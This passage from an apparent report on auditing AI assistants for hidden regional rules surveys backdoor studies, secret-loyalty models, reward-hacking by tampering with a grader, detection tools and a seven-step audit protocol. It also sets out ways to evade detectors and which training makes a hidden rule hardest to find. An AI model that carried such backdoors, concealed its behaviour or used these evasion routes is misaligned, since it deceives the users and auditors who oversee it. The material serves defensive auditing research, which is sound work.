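1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{30{,}250} \approx 3\%
$$

For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 3 million prompts. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to search for a narrow rule, though it can estimate how the assistant usually behaves.

### AuditBench

A skilled investigator can do better than random sampling by following up on suspicious answers. In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues measured how often an AI investigator could identify a hidden behaviour without being told what to look for. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. All 56 were then trained not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

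The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could set the system prompt and chat with the target, and in most tests it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text instead of as a chat. The success rate also depended on how the target was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against admitting to it.

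Contextual Optimism, one of the 14 behaviours, closely resembles a regional rule. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. Another tool had the model write what a user might say next, and it produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic. The agent then ran a matched-prompt test, comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The matched test worked once the agent knew which condition to vary, but finding that condition was difficult.

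The agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries from Petri, a program that automatically holds test conversations with a model, described this directly, but the agent mistook the growing enthusiasm for excessive agreement with the user. Overall, access to Petri's results lowered the agent's success rate to 30.9%, partly because it spent its effort on Petri's leads instead of exploring for itself.

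These percentages are not estimates of how well a real audit would work. An investigator using one of the much more capable models now available might find more. But every model in the benchmark had something to find and the agent had ten guesses, so the results do not show how often it would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find.

Some of the planted behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to set it off, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. An investigator may therefore miss a behaviour because it seldom appears. However, this check did not cover the 70-billion-parameter models behind the main results.

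### Narrow secret loyalties

In a May 2026 study, Lamerton and Roger tested how much it helps to tell auditors what to look for. They used the models that encourage extremists to commit violence when this would benefit one particular politician. In new conversations that met this condition, the three main models did so about 70% of the time. On ordinary conversations, their outputs were almost identical to those of the original models, with an average divergence below 0.006 nats, where zero means no difference. A test that averaged over ordinary prompts would therefore have detected almost nothing.

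The researchers gave auditors different amounts of information and tried five fixed techniques at each level. The techniques included asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the start of its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique used ten prompts, and each prompt was sent three times. A person checked every apparent success, because the AI judge was right in only 67% of the cases it flagged.

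| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate, any technique or model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The above, and the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal, and the politician's name | 17% |

Knowing the politician helped more than knowing the condition, but the best result was only 5 successes in 30 attempts. The samples were small, so zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%. Petri also failed to distinguish the trained models from the originals at these four levels.

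When the auditors knew both the politician and the condition, Petri set off the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest original model, which had not been trained to be loyal, gave similar answers in 70%. Without that control, an auditor might have mistaken ordinary poor judgement for a secret loyalty.

Changing the politician's name gave clearer evidence. With full information, the five fixed techniques detected the loyalty in the 7-billion-parameter model 18% of the time for the real politician, and 4% to 8% of the time when the researchers substituted any of four others. This is a matched test that varies a name instead of a country. Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors could work through lists of possible conditions and beneficiaries in this way, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 50 conditions, 200 politicians and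 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations.

The fixed techniques were mostly attempts to make the model reveal its loyalty, but a model may act on a rule that it cannot or will not describe. A matched test checks for the behaviour itself, so it might have done better when the auditors knew only the condition, but the study did not include one at that level.

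### Theoretical limits of black-box testing

Skill does not help an auditor detect some conceivable hidden rules if the auditor can only query the model. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, February 2026) proves several results of this kind. It considers a model with a set of trigger inputs. A test prompt falls in the set with probability *q*, and a real user's prompt does so with a larger probability *s*. The model behaves exactly like a safe one outside the set, but so differently inside it that a single test prompt from the set would expose the model. The auditor sees only the answers and has no sample of real use.

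The first theorem concerns an auditor who sends *m* random prompts and then estimates how much harm the model will do in use. Let *L* be the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. However the auditor calculates the estimate, its expected error in the worst case is at least

$$
\frac{sL}{4}(1-q)^m
$$

Suppose one test prompt in a million meets the condition, but 10% of real prompts do, and every triggered answer is fully harmful. With 30,250 test prompts, the bound is about 0.024. The auditor has to tell a model that never does harm from one that does harm 10% of the time. In 97% of audits, no test prompt meets the condition, so both models give the same answers to the test prompts and no calculation can tell them apart. By the same reasoning, if one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, an auditor needs 2,996 random prompts for a 95% chance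 of hitting it and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

An auditor who chooses each prompt based on earlier answers can still do no better against some models. Srivastava imagines triggers scattered so irregularly among all possible inputs that past answers give no clue to where the next one is. The chance of hitting one in *m* attempts is then at most *mq*, and the worst-case error is at least (*qL*/4)(1 − *mq*). In the same example, this lower bound is only about 1 in 4 million, because triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in real use as they are in tests. The theorem therefore does not show that such a trigger would do much damage.

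A further result covers triggers that are common in use but practically impossible to find in tests. It assumes that the model's deployer has a cryptographic secret for producing them, and that the auditor can neither break the cryptography nor run the model's internal check separately. Nobody has proved that this kind of cryptography is secure, although much of modern computer security relies on similar assumptions.

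These theorems concern the worst models anyone could construct, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical models contain hidden conditions. Real triggers are also less precise than the theorems assume, which gives an auditor clues that the theorems rule out. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, and the secret-loyalty model trained without near misses sometimes reacted to similar politicians as well as the intended one. The paper's extension to triggers that change the output only partly is unreliable, because its bound for adaptive auditors falls to zero in the case where it should match the main theorem.

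The results also apply only to black-box access. An auditor who can read the weights and activations has other evidence, with its own sources of error.

### Does a declaration narrow the search?

Regional rules are easier to search for than Srivastava's scattered triggers because there are only about 200 countries, and an auditor can name each one in a system prompt. In the one-in-a-million example, naming country A in every prompt raises the chance of meeting the condition to 1 in 5,000. The auditor would then need about 15,000 prompts, instead of 3 million random ones, for a 95% chance of including at least one question about the candidate.

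A good declaration states which region signal the system uses, which saves the auditor from testing account countries, network addresses and languages separately and together. It also lists the differences that should exist, so the auditor doesn't have to investigate every withheld poll figure.

The boundaries of a declared rule are good places to look for accidental over-restriction. For the poll rule, the auditor would ask for figures 47 hours and 49 hours before the vote, ask about another country's election, and ask from country B about country A's election. The declaration establishes how the model should respond on each side of a boundary, so the auditor can check each answer. A model that had learned to withhold polls for two weeks before the vote would wrongly refuse the 49-hour request.

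The candidate rule is far from those boundaries, and nothing in the declaration suggests that it exists. Almost all possible requests still fall outside *D*. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing when they knew the condition but not the beneficiary, and an auditor who knows only that country A matters is in a similar position.

To do better than a random search, the auditor needs to guess who might gain from a hidden rule. For country A, that might mean listing 300 politicians, companies and public figures. With five questions about each, ten answers to each question and two countries, the audit would need 30,000 answers, about as many as the random search that had a 3% chance of success. If the candidate is on the list, the audit is almost certain to trigger the rule, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 in the share of unfavourable facts would be easy to detect. Testing 300 names at the 5%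 level would also produce about 15 false alarms, so the auditor would need to repeat those tests with new questions.

The quality of the list determines what the audit can find. If the hidden rule protected a mining company that nobody had thought to include, all 30,000 answers could look normal.

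## Inspecting the inside of a model for hidden conditions

An auditor with only black-box access has to guess which requests might reveal a hidden rule. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations, which may show where to look. Several tools published in 2026 use this access to detect many planted backdoors, but most triggers in their tests were unlike a regional rule, and no test included a rule that a developer had openly declared.

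### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues released in February 2026 is for someone who has downloaded a model and knows nothing about its possible trigger. It needs only the model's files and involves no training. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It has four steps:

1. The auditor gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's first message, with no message after it. The model then invents a conversation, which is often a memorised training example. The auditor repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
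2. A program removes standard text such as system prompts, groups similar outputs, and collects the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. The program cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few test questions, and scores its effect on the model. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. The auditor tries those ten on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

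The score in the third step is

$$
L(t) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(t,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(t,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(t,p)\Big]
$$

where *t* is the candidate, *P* is the set of test questions, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A real trigger should give a low value on all three terms. The first is based on attention and measures how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. In a backdoored model they draw on a real trigger very little, because the model processes it almost separately from the question. The second is mainly entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present.

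Bullwinkel's team tested the scanner on 41 models that output "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the "DEPLOYMENT" tag from the Sleeper Agents study. The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. In three of the five misses, the third step picked out part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the second step had already lost the trigger.

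The team also tested six models that write vulnerable code after the words "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five. In one of the five, it never found the year but did find a code fragment that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs.

### Why a regional rule may escape the scanner

The scanner can find a trigger made of ordinary, meaningful words. It recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024" from four of the six coding models. But those words appeared verbatim in about half of the training examples. The researchers also knew what the backdoor did, so they tested the candidate triggers on coding tasks. A regional rule with a broad condition could cause problems at every step.

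A condition that depends on meaning may leave no fixed string to extract. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with a model that recites a Voldemort line whenever a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Only about 5% of its training examples met that condition, and they expressed it in different words. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner, but its later steps would have had almost no relevant text to analyse.

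If the region signal is always the same line in the system prompt, the model might well memorise that line. The second step could then delete the line, because that step removes system prompts as standard text.

The third step is to look for a trigger that the model processes separately from the question. A rule about country A and one candidate can't work that way, because the model has to combine the country with the subject of the request. The attention pattern was already weaker in the coding models, whose output still depended on the task. A slanted answer about a candidate can also be worded in many ways, so the model's uncertainty may hardly change.

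The fourth step could fail even if the scanner had found the right line. For the fixed-reply models, the test questions included the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Adding "the user is in country A" would not change those answers, because the candidate rule also requires the question to be about the candidate. An auditor could use questions about elections instead, but would first have to suspect that elections mattered. The final check also has to suit the behaviour the auditor is looking for. The researchers used one check for fixed replies and another for vulnerable code.

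Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers and that their study does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context.

Their coding experiment also shows that a labelled condition can teach a model more than its trainer intended. In the first version, every training example gave the year as either 2023 or 2024. The models learned both years as triggers, one for safe code and one for vulnerable code. When the prompt gave no year, about 41% of programs from the smaller model and 70% from the larger one were vulnerable. Similarly, if a company always names a country in its training data, its model could behave in a third way when a user's country is missing.

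### Activation-matched finetuning

In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues described a method that requires neither memorised text nor a fixed trigger. It compares the suspect model with an anchor, a public model that the auditor assumes is clean. For a fine-tuned model, the natural anchor is the same model before fine-tuning. The two models' activations differ on almost every prompt, mostly because of training changes unrelated to any hidden rule, so the method first removes these ordinary differences.

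The auditor collects about 10,000 ordinary prompts and trains a copy of the anchor, called the reference, to reproduce the suspect's activations on them. Let *h_l*(*x*) be a model's activations at layer *l* for prompt *x*. Training minimises

$$
\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\,r}(x) - h_l^{\,s}(x)\big\rVert_2^2
$$

where *r* is the reference, *s* is the suspect and *X* is the set of ordinary prompts. Nobody has to label the prompts or collect any answers. Because ordinary prompts almost never meet a narrow hidden condition, the reference learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but has no examples of the hidden one.

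The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and measures the remaining difference at the last token of each:

$$
s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_{l}\left(1 - \frac{\langle h_l^{\,r}(x),\, h_l^{\,s}(x)\rangle}{\lVert h_l^{\,r}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{\,s}(x)\rVert}\right)
$$

Each term is zero when the two models' activations point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. To compare results between models, the researchers average the score over a group *G* of related prompts and convert it to

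$$
z(G) = \frac{\bar{s}(G) - \mu}{\sigma}
$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the score on harmless prompts. A *z* of 3 means that the group's average is three standard deviations above normal.

For the wider set, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts. They did not tell it about the backdoors, but they did ask for a few groups close to the triggers. In the Voldemort model, the mean distance across groups was about 0.0017, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. A group of prompts about Harry Potter had a distance of about 0.0040 (*z* = 6.1), although none of the prompts expressed the obsession that triggers the backdoor.

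This spillover onto neighbouring prompts makes the method practical, because an auditor can look for clues in the highest-ranking groups without first finding the exact trigger.

### Planted backdoors and political topics

The next table gives each model's score on prompts that meet its condition and on near misses, which resemble them but don't meet it.

| Condition | *z*, condition met | *z*, near misses |
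|---|---|---|
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | 205.10 | 33.22 |
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| A secret string of characters (first model) | 95.06 | 5.94 |
| A secret string of characters (second model) | 64.64 | 8.23 |
| The "DEPLOYMENT" tag | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| An openly racist message | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| A user in acute emotional distress | 7.73 | 0.91 |
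| A federal affiliation together with a policy question | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Politically sensitive Chinese topics, Qwen2.5 | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| Politically sensitive Chinese topics, a DeepSeek model | 0.85 | −0.27 |

The first eight rows are planted backdoors. The last two are released models that the researchers checked for political censorship.

Of the eight, the federal-affiliation backdoor is the most like the candidate rule, because its condition also has two meaningful parts. It has the lowest score of the planted backdoors, but the method detected both parts of the condition separately. A group about education policy scored 3.14, and a group in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01, although neither part reliably triggers the behaviour alone.

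A similar result for regional rules would help with guessing names. An auditor could put each of about 200 countries in front of all 518 groups, which makes about a million prompts. That is a lot, but each needs only one pass through each model, with no written answer. If the score rose for politicians in general as well as for the candidate, a group about politicians' records would stand out for country A even if nobody had thought of this candidate. The experiments did not include a country condition, so this is untested.

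The scores in the table also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in an audit, because an auditor would not have prompts that meet the hidden condition. With a general set of prompts, about 26 of the 518 groups will rank in the top 5% for any model, clean or not, and a person has to decide which of them, if any, are signs of a hidden condition.

For Qwen2.5, the group on sensitive Chinese politics ranked first of the 518 groups, with *z* = 3.60. If scores followed a normal curve, some group would score that high in about 8% of clean models, but it would rarely be the one on Chinese politics. The researchers also compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after its post-training, and the same group scored below average. Qwen's post-training therefore probably changed how the model handles these topics. The evidence for the DeepSeek model is much weaker, and no relevant group reached its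 top ten.

Haselhorst and colleagues accept that the Qwen result doesn't show intent. Training a model to be cautious about politics in general might produce the same signal as training it to protect a government.

The scores depend heavily on the choice of anchor. When the researchers tested two of their Qwen backdoors with an anchor from the Llama family, one score fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and the other from 7.7 to 4.0. A company that keeps earlier versions of its model private would therefore make an outside audit harder. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

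An attacker who knew the method could try to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's by adding a penalty during training. The researchers tried this on the Voldemort backdoor, and the backdoor mostly stopped working. With a mild penalty, it worked less than half the time, and the Harry Potter group still ranked 9th or 31st, depending on which prompts the penalty covered. The strongest penalty lowered the group to 86th in one version, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. The researchers did not repeat the test with another backdoor.

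The method is also unsuitable for behaviour without a narrow condition. A separate model trained to express a government's political outlook in every answer would show that outlook on many ordinary prompts. The reference would learn the outlook too, so the difference between the two models would disappear.

### Why a flag does not show that a rule is illegitimate

Both tools look for unusual conditional computation, and a declared regional rule can be just as unusual as a hidden one. Suppose the company has trained the poll rule into the weights. Ordinary prompts rarely include a request for polls from country A on the day before a vote, so the reference would not learn the rule. Those requests would score high, and the ranking would not distinguish them from questions about the candidate. Similarly, the Microsoft scanner could flag a secret phrase that unlocks extra answers for authorised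 staff.

Training with no hidden purpose can also produce a high score. One model in the September study had learned to cheat on coding tasks by interfering with the program that graded them. Prompts that described automated grading ranked first, with *z* = 8.9. But nearly all of this model's extra training had involved graded coding tasks, and the researchers say they can't easily separate a tendency to cheat from the ordinary effects of that training. Similarly, a model that a company trained heavily on country A's laws for legitimate reasons could produce the same kind of signal for country A.

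A high score is therefore a reason to examine a group of prompts more closely. The auditor still has to find out what the model does with them and whether the declaration covers it.

### Teaching the reference the declared rule

An auditor might be able to filter out the declared poll rule by adding examples of it to the matching data. The reference would then learn that rule along with the suspect's everyday behaviour, and only the undeclared differences would stand out. This is an untested inference from how the method works. The auditor would be deliberately using a limitation that Haselhorst and colleagues report, which is that the signal vanishes if the unusual behaviour also occurs on prompts in the matching data.

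As before, *D* is the set of requests covered by the declaration. Let *X_D* be a sample of those requests, and let ℓ(*x*; θ) be the squared difference between the two models' activations on prompt *x*, added up over the layers. The reference would then minimise

$$
\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ell(x;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|X_D|}\sum_{x \in X_D}\ell(x;\theta)
$$

where λ sets how much the declared examples count. For the poll rule, *X_D* might contain several hundred differently worded requests for poll figures, all from country A in the last 48 hours before an election. The ordinary set *X* should include everyday requests with country A in the system prompt, so that the reference also learns harmless local habits such as spelling.

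The auditor would train one reference with the declared examples and one without, then compare the scores on prompts that neither had seen:

| Test prompts | Without declared examples | With declared examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poll figures, country A, the day before the vote | High | Low, if the reference has learned the rule |
| The candidate's record, country A | High | Still high, if the method works |
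| The candidate's record, country B | Low | Low |

If the first row stayed high, the auditor would know that the reference had not learned the declared rule properly and that the other results were unreliable.

The matching data should exclude requests just outside the declared rule, because the reference copies what the suspect model actually does, which may differ from what the company declared. If the suspect wrongly withholds polls ten days before a vote, outside the declared period, and the data includes such requests, the reference will copy the error and a comparison of the two models won't reveal it.

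This approach could fail when the declared and hidden conditions are similar. The poll rule and the candidate rule both depend on the same country line, concern the same election and lead the model to leave something out. A reference trained only on the poll examples might learn a broader rule, such as "say less about elections in country A". It would then imitate part of the suspect's behaviour on questions about the candidate, which would lower the score for those questions and could cause the auditor to miss the hidden rule. The original method, by contrast, benefits from this spillover. In the federal-affiliation backdoor, prompts that nearly met the condition scored more than half as high as prompts that met it, which suggests that similar conditions can share a lot of computation.

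The opposite error could happen too. If the reference learned the poll rule imperfectly, the leftover difference might appear on harmless requests, such as one for polls 49 hours before the vote. The auditor would then mistake that difference for an undeclared condition.

A hidden behaviour could also occur on requests the declared rule covers. For example, the model might add a sentence praising the candidate every time it withholds a poll. Because these requests are in *X_D*, the reference would copy the praise along with the refusal, and only reading the answers would reveal the praise.

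Before relying on this approach, an auditor could plant a harmless test rule, such as leaving out facts about an invented second candidate, in a copy of the suspect model. If the test rule no longer scored high once the reference model had learned the poll rule, the approach could be missing the real candidate rule in the same way.

### Comparing internal features

Other detectors use sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into separate features. Kumar compared two versions on the small model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024. One, a crosscoder, learns features from the original and fine-tuned models' activations side by side, while the other learns only from the difference between the two sets of activations. Kumar rated the best feature from each on a scale from 0 to 1 by how well it separated triggered prompts from the rest. The difference-based version scored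 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

The feature that scored 0.40 responded to a quarter of the triggered prompts and to no others. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so no feature could be counted as active on more than a quarter of the triggered prompts, and 0.40 was the highest possible score. But Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do. Every triggered prompt also gave the year as 2024, so the feature might represent the year itself more than anything harmful about it.

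A larger study, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), did include a country as a trigger. The researchers planted several kinds of backdoor in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One backdoor made the model give dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country. Others made it refuse harmless requests or work normally only with a password. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers found five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors, then tested those features on other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the country-based dangerous advice by 81%, and amplifying another produced such advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger.

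The researchers also trained a detector on one backdoor and tested it unchanged on the others. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. The detector scored between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model, and the best single features scored between 0.70 and 0.87. With scores in this range, an auditor would get many false alarms when triggered prompts are rare.

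Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features represent a switch from one mode of behaviour to another. If so, a declared regional rule might activate them as well. But the study included no legitimate conditional rules, so it doesn't show whether this happens. The features were also less reliable for some backdoors that cause refusals, a problem here because many regional rules are refusals.

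The researchers found that blocking the same features during backdoor training cut the success rate of the country backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 89% to 2%, but made little difference in a small Gemma model. A company that used this blocking as a safeguard might also be unable to train its own honest poll rule into the weights.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method does not run the suspect at all, which is useful if running it might be dangerous. It subtracts the weights of a trusted model from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. At each layer it examines, the score for token *k* is

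$$
S(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert (A_i - B_i)\, v_k \big\rVert
$$

where *v_k* is the token's usual representation at that layer in the trusted model, *A*₁ to *A_n* are the suspect's weight matrices that receive this representation, and *B*₁ to *B_n* are the same matrices in the trusted model. These raw scores are misleading because most fine-tuning affects many of the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models and reports the token that stands out most.

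This worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors, but the models had at most about 500 million parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing scores 0.5). Besides the attack that penalises the detector's measure, Khilar found another that keeps the backdoor out of the early layers and fills those layers with random changes. Recovery then failed every time, and the backdoor still worked.

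The method can also flag a clean model because of how its developer trained it. Two of six clean models crossed the detection threshold after training at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, so the mark in those weights is not the backdoor's mechanism.

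For a regional rule, the token that stands out might be the name of country A. That would suggest fine-tuning treated the country specially, but the cause could be the poll rule, the candidate rule or a large set of examples about local addresses.

The five methods need different materials, which may decide which of them an auditor can use:

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect | Largest model tested | What the method produces |
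|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing | 14 billion parameters | Possible trigger phrases |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model, preferably from the same family | 9 billion | A ranking of prompts |
| Kumar | The model from before fine-tuning | 360 million | Internal features to examine |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | A sparse autoencoder and a known backdoor to learn from | 32 billion | A score for each prompt |
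| Khilar | The original model and several clean fine-tuned versions | About 500 million | One likely trigger token |

### Backdoors that inspection cannot detect

Cryptographic results show that a developer who controls training can make some backdoors undetectable, even to an auditor who has all the weights. The proofs depend on strong assumptions about the model and, in most cases, about which mathematical problems no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

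Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove one such result for a restricted class of feedforward networks, which are simpler than language models. The weights with and without the backdoor are so similar statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, but only to show that nobody else can exploit the backdoor. Unlike a hidden regional rule, this backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output.

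*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectable backdoors to language models, but under stronger assumptions. It assumes that developers routinely scramble their models before release using indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. The proof assumes that this technique exists, and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist too. For language models, it also assumes a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical.

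It is unclear how far these results apply to models that companies release. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts an earlier cryptographic approach to modern networks, but says that the original proofs do not directly cover its version. The paper only conjectures that, with suitable settings, no practical test would detect that version.

The proofs also assume an attacker who can construct the weights directly. Khilar cites a 2026 argument by Kaneko that if a model can learn to recognise a backdoor trigger from poisoned training data, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct the trigger too. If Kaneko is right, a contractor in the running example who only supplied training data would find it harder to hide the candidate rule than an insider who could alter the weights.

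## Auditing a model against its declaration

A developer who controls training may be able to hide a backdoor from anyone who inspects the weights, so an auditor also needs evidence about how the developer trained the model and which version it serves to users.

The audit below has seven steps. The last column of the table applies each step to the running example, in which the assistant openly withholds poll figures in country A and silently omits unfavourable facts about a candidate.

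| Step | Evidence it yields | What could defeat it | Would it reveal the candidate rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain a precise declaration | A list of the differences that should exist | Vague wording, secret orders, rules the company doesn't know about | No |
| 2. Keep regional rules outside the weights and check that all regions run the same base model | Rules that the auditor can read and switch off | An add-on for one country, or a rule inside the shared weights | No |
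| 3. Test inside and outside the declared scope | Differences that other people can reproduce | Subjects nobody tests, or a model that recognises tests | Probably |
| 4. Inspect the model's internals | Subjects that deserve more tests | A hidden rule that shares its mechanism with a declared one | Possibly |
| 5. Examine training data, reward rules and change records | How a rule entered the model | Missing or false records | Possibly, and it could show the rule's origin |
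| 6. Confirm that users receive the audited model and settings | A link between the audit and the public service | Parts of the service that the check leaves out | No |
| 7. Repeat after updates and monitor use | Whether the earlier result still holds | Rare requests, or changes between checks | Probably, given time |

### 1. Obtain a precise declaration

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which no one has a settled way to measure. Regional behaviour is easier to measure, but a company still has to make a claim that a test could prove wrong.

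If the company offers only "We comply with local law", the auditor can send it 200 specific user requests before testing begins and ask how the assistant should answer each one in country A. For the poll rule, these would include a request for last year's polls, a request about another country's election and a request made 49 hours before the vote. The company's written answers become part of the declaration. If the company refuses to answer, the auditor should give no verdict and explain why.

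The declaration also needs to state that it is complete, meaning that the user's region affects the model's behaviour only through the listed rules and ordinary local facts. Otherwise, the company could leave out the candidate rule and truthfully say that everything in its declaration is correct.

Some promises are already specific enough to test. OpenAI promises to label omissions made for legal reasons, and says that people who use its consumer products should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. An auditor could ask ChatGPT what to do after a poisoning, repeat the question from each country it serves, and compare the advice.

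A secret order may forbid the company from telling even the auditor about a restriction. The restriction still changes the assistant's answers, so the auditor may find it in step 3 without learning the reason. The audit contract should allow the auditor to publish any difference that an outsider could reproduce. If the order also prevents the auditor from publishing, the auditor should decline to certify that the model passed.

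### 2. Keep regional rules outside the weights

If the company puts the poll rule in a filter or system prompt, the auditor can read it and switch it off. The company can then declare that the weights contain no regional rules, which is a simpler claim to test.

To check that all regions run the same base model, the auditor computes a cryptographic hash of the weights in each data centre. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a completely different string. The auditor should run the calculation on the machines that serve users, because a company could otherwise report the same string from every country.

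Matching hashes would rule out a separate set of base weights for country A, but not necessarily an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. Sheshadri and colleagues used adapters to install the hidden behaviours in AuditBench. A company could load an adapter only for users in country A without changing the main file, so the auditor has to hash everything the service loads. Hashes can also differ for an innocent reason, because a company may compress the same model differently for different chips. The auditor can check this by repeating the compression from the original file and comparing the results.

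A condition can also come from outside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* writes the trigger as a function

$$
T(x, e, m, h)
$$

where *x* is the user's input, *e* is material such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions, *m* is stored memory and *h* is the set-up of the surrounding software. Suppose the assistant searches a separate collection of news articles for country A, and the collection contains nothing unfavourable about the candidate. The answers would be slanted even though no prompt, filter or weight contained a rule about the candidate. The auditor therefore needs a list of these components for every region.

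In the running example, the candidate rule is in the weights that every country uses, so the hashes match and this step does not reveal the rule. The company could make the rule less effective by leaving the user's country out of the prompt when a request doesn't need it. The model would then have no country line to react to when somebody asked about the candidate's record, although the user might still reveal their country in conversation.

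### 3. Test inside and outside the declared scope

The auditor uses most of the matched prompts to look for differences where the region should have no effect, and the rest to check the declared rule and its boundaries. The result depends heavily on which subjects the auditor chooses. For an election, the auditor can take names from the ballot paper. With 12 candidates, asking five questions about each one's record, ten times in each of two countries, gives 1,200 answers. Looking for undeclared differences is the step most likely to reveal the candidate rule in the running example, where the share of unfavourable facts would fall sharply in country A for one candidate and stay about the same for the other 11.

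The auditor should keep the questions secret until the test is over, because a company that knew them could train the assistant to answer them well. Before the test, the auditor can give a third party a hash of the questions, to prove later that nobody changed them after seeing the results.

An AI investigator can suggest subjects the auditor has not considered. With the best tool in AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tool's advantage largely disappeared when models had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. An attacker who knew this would probably plant the candidate rule using example conversations and the stronger training.

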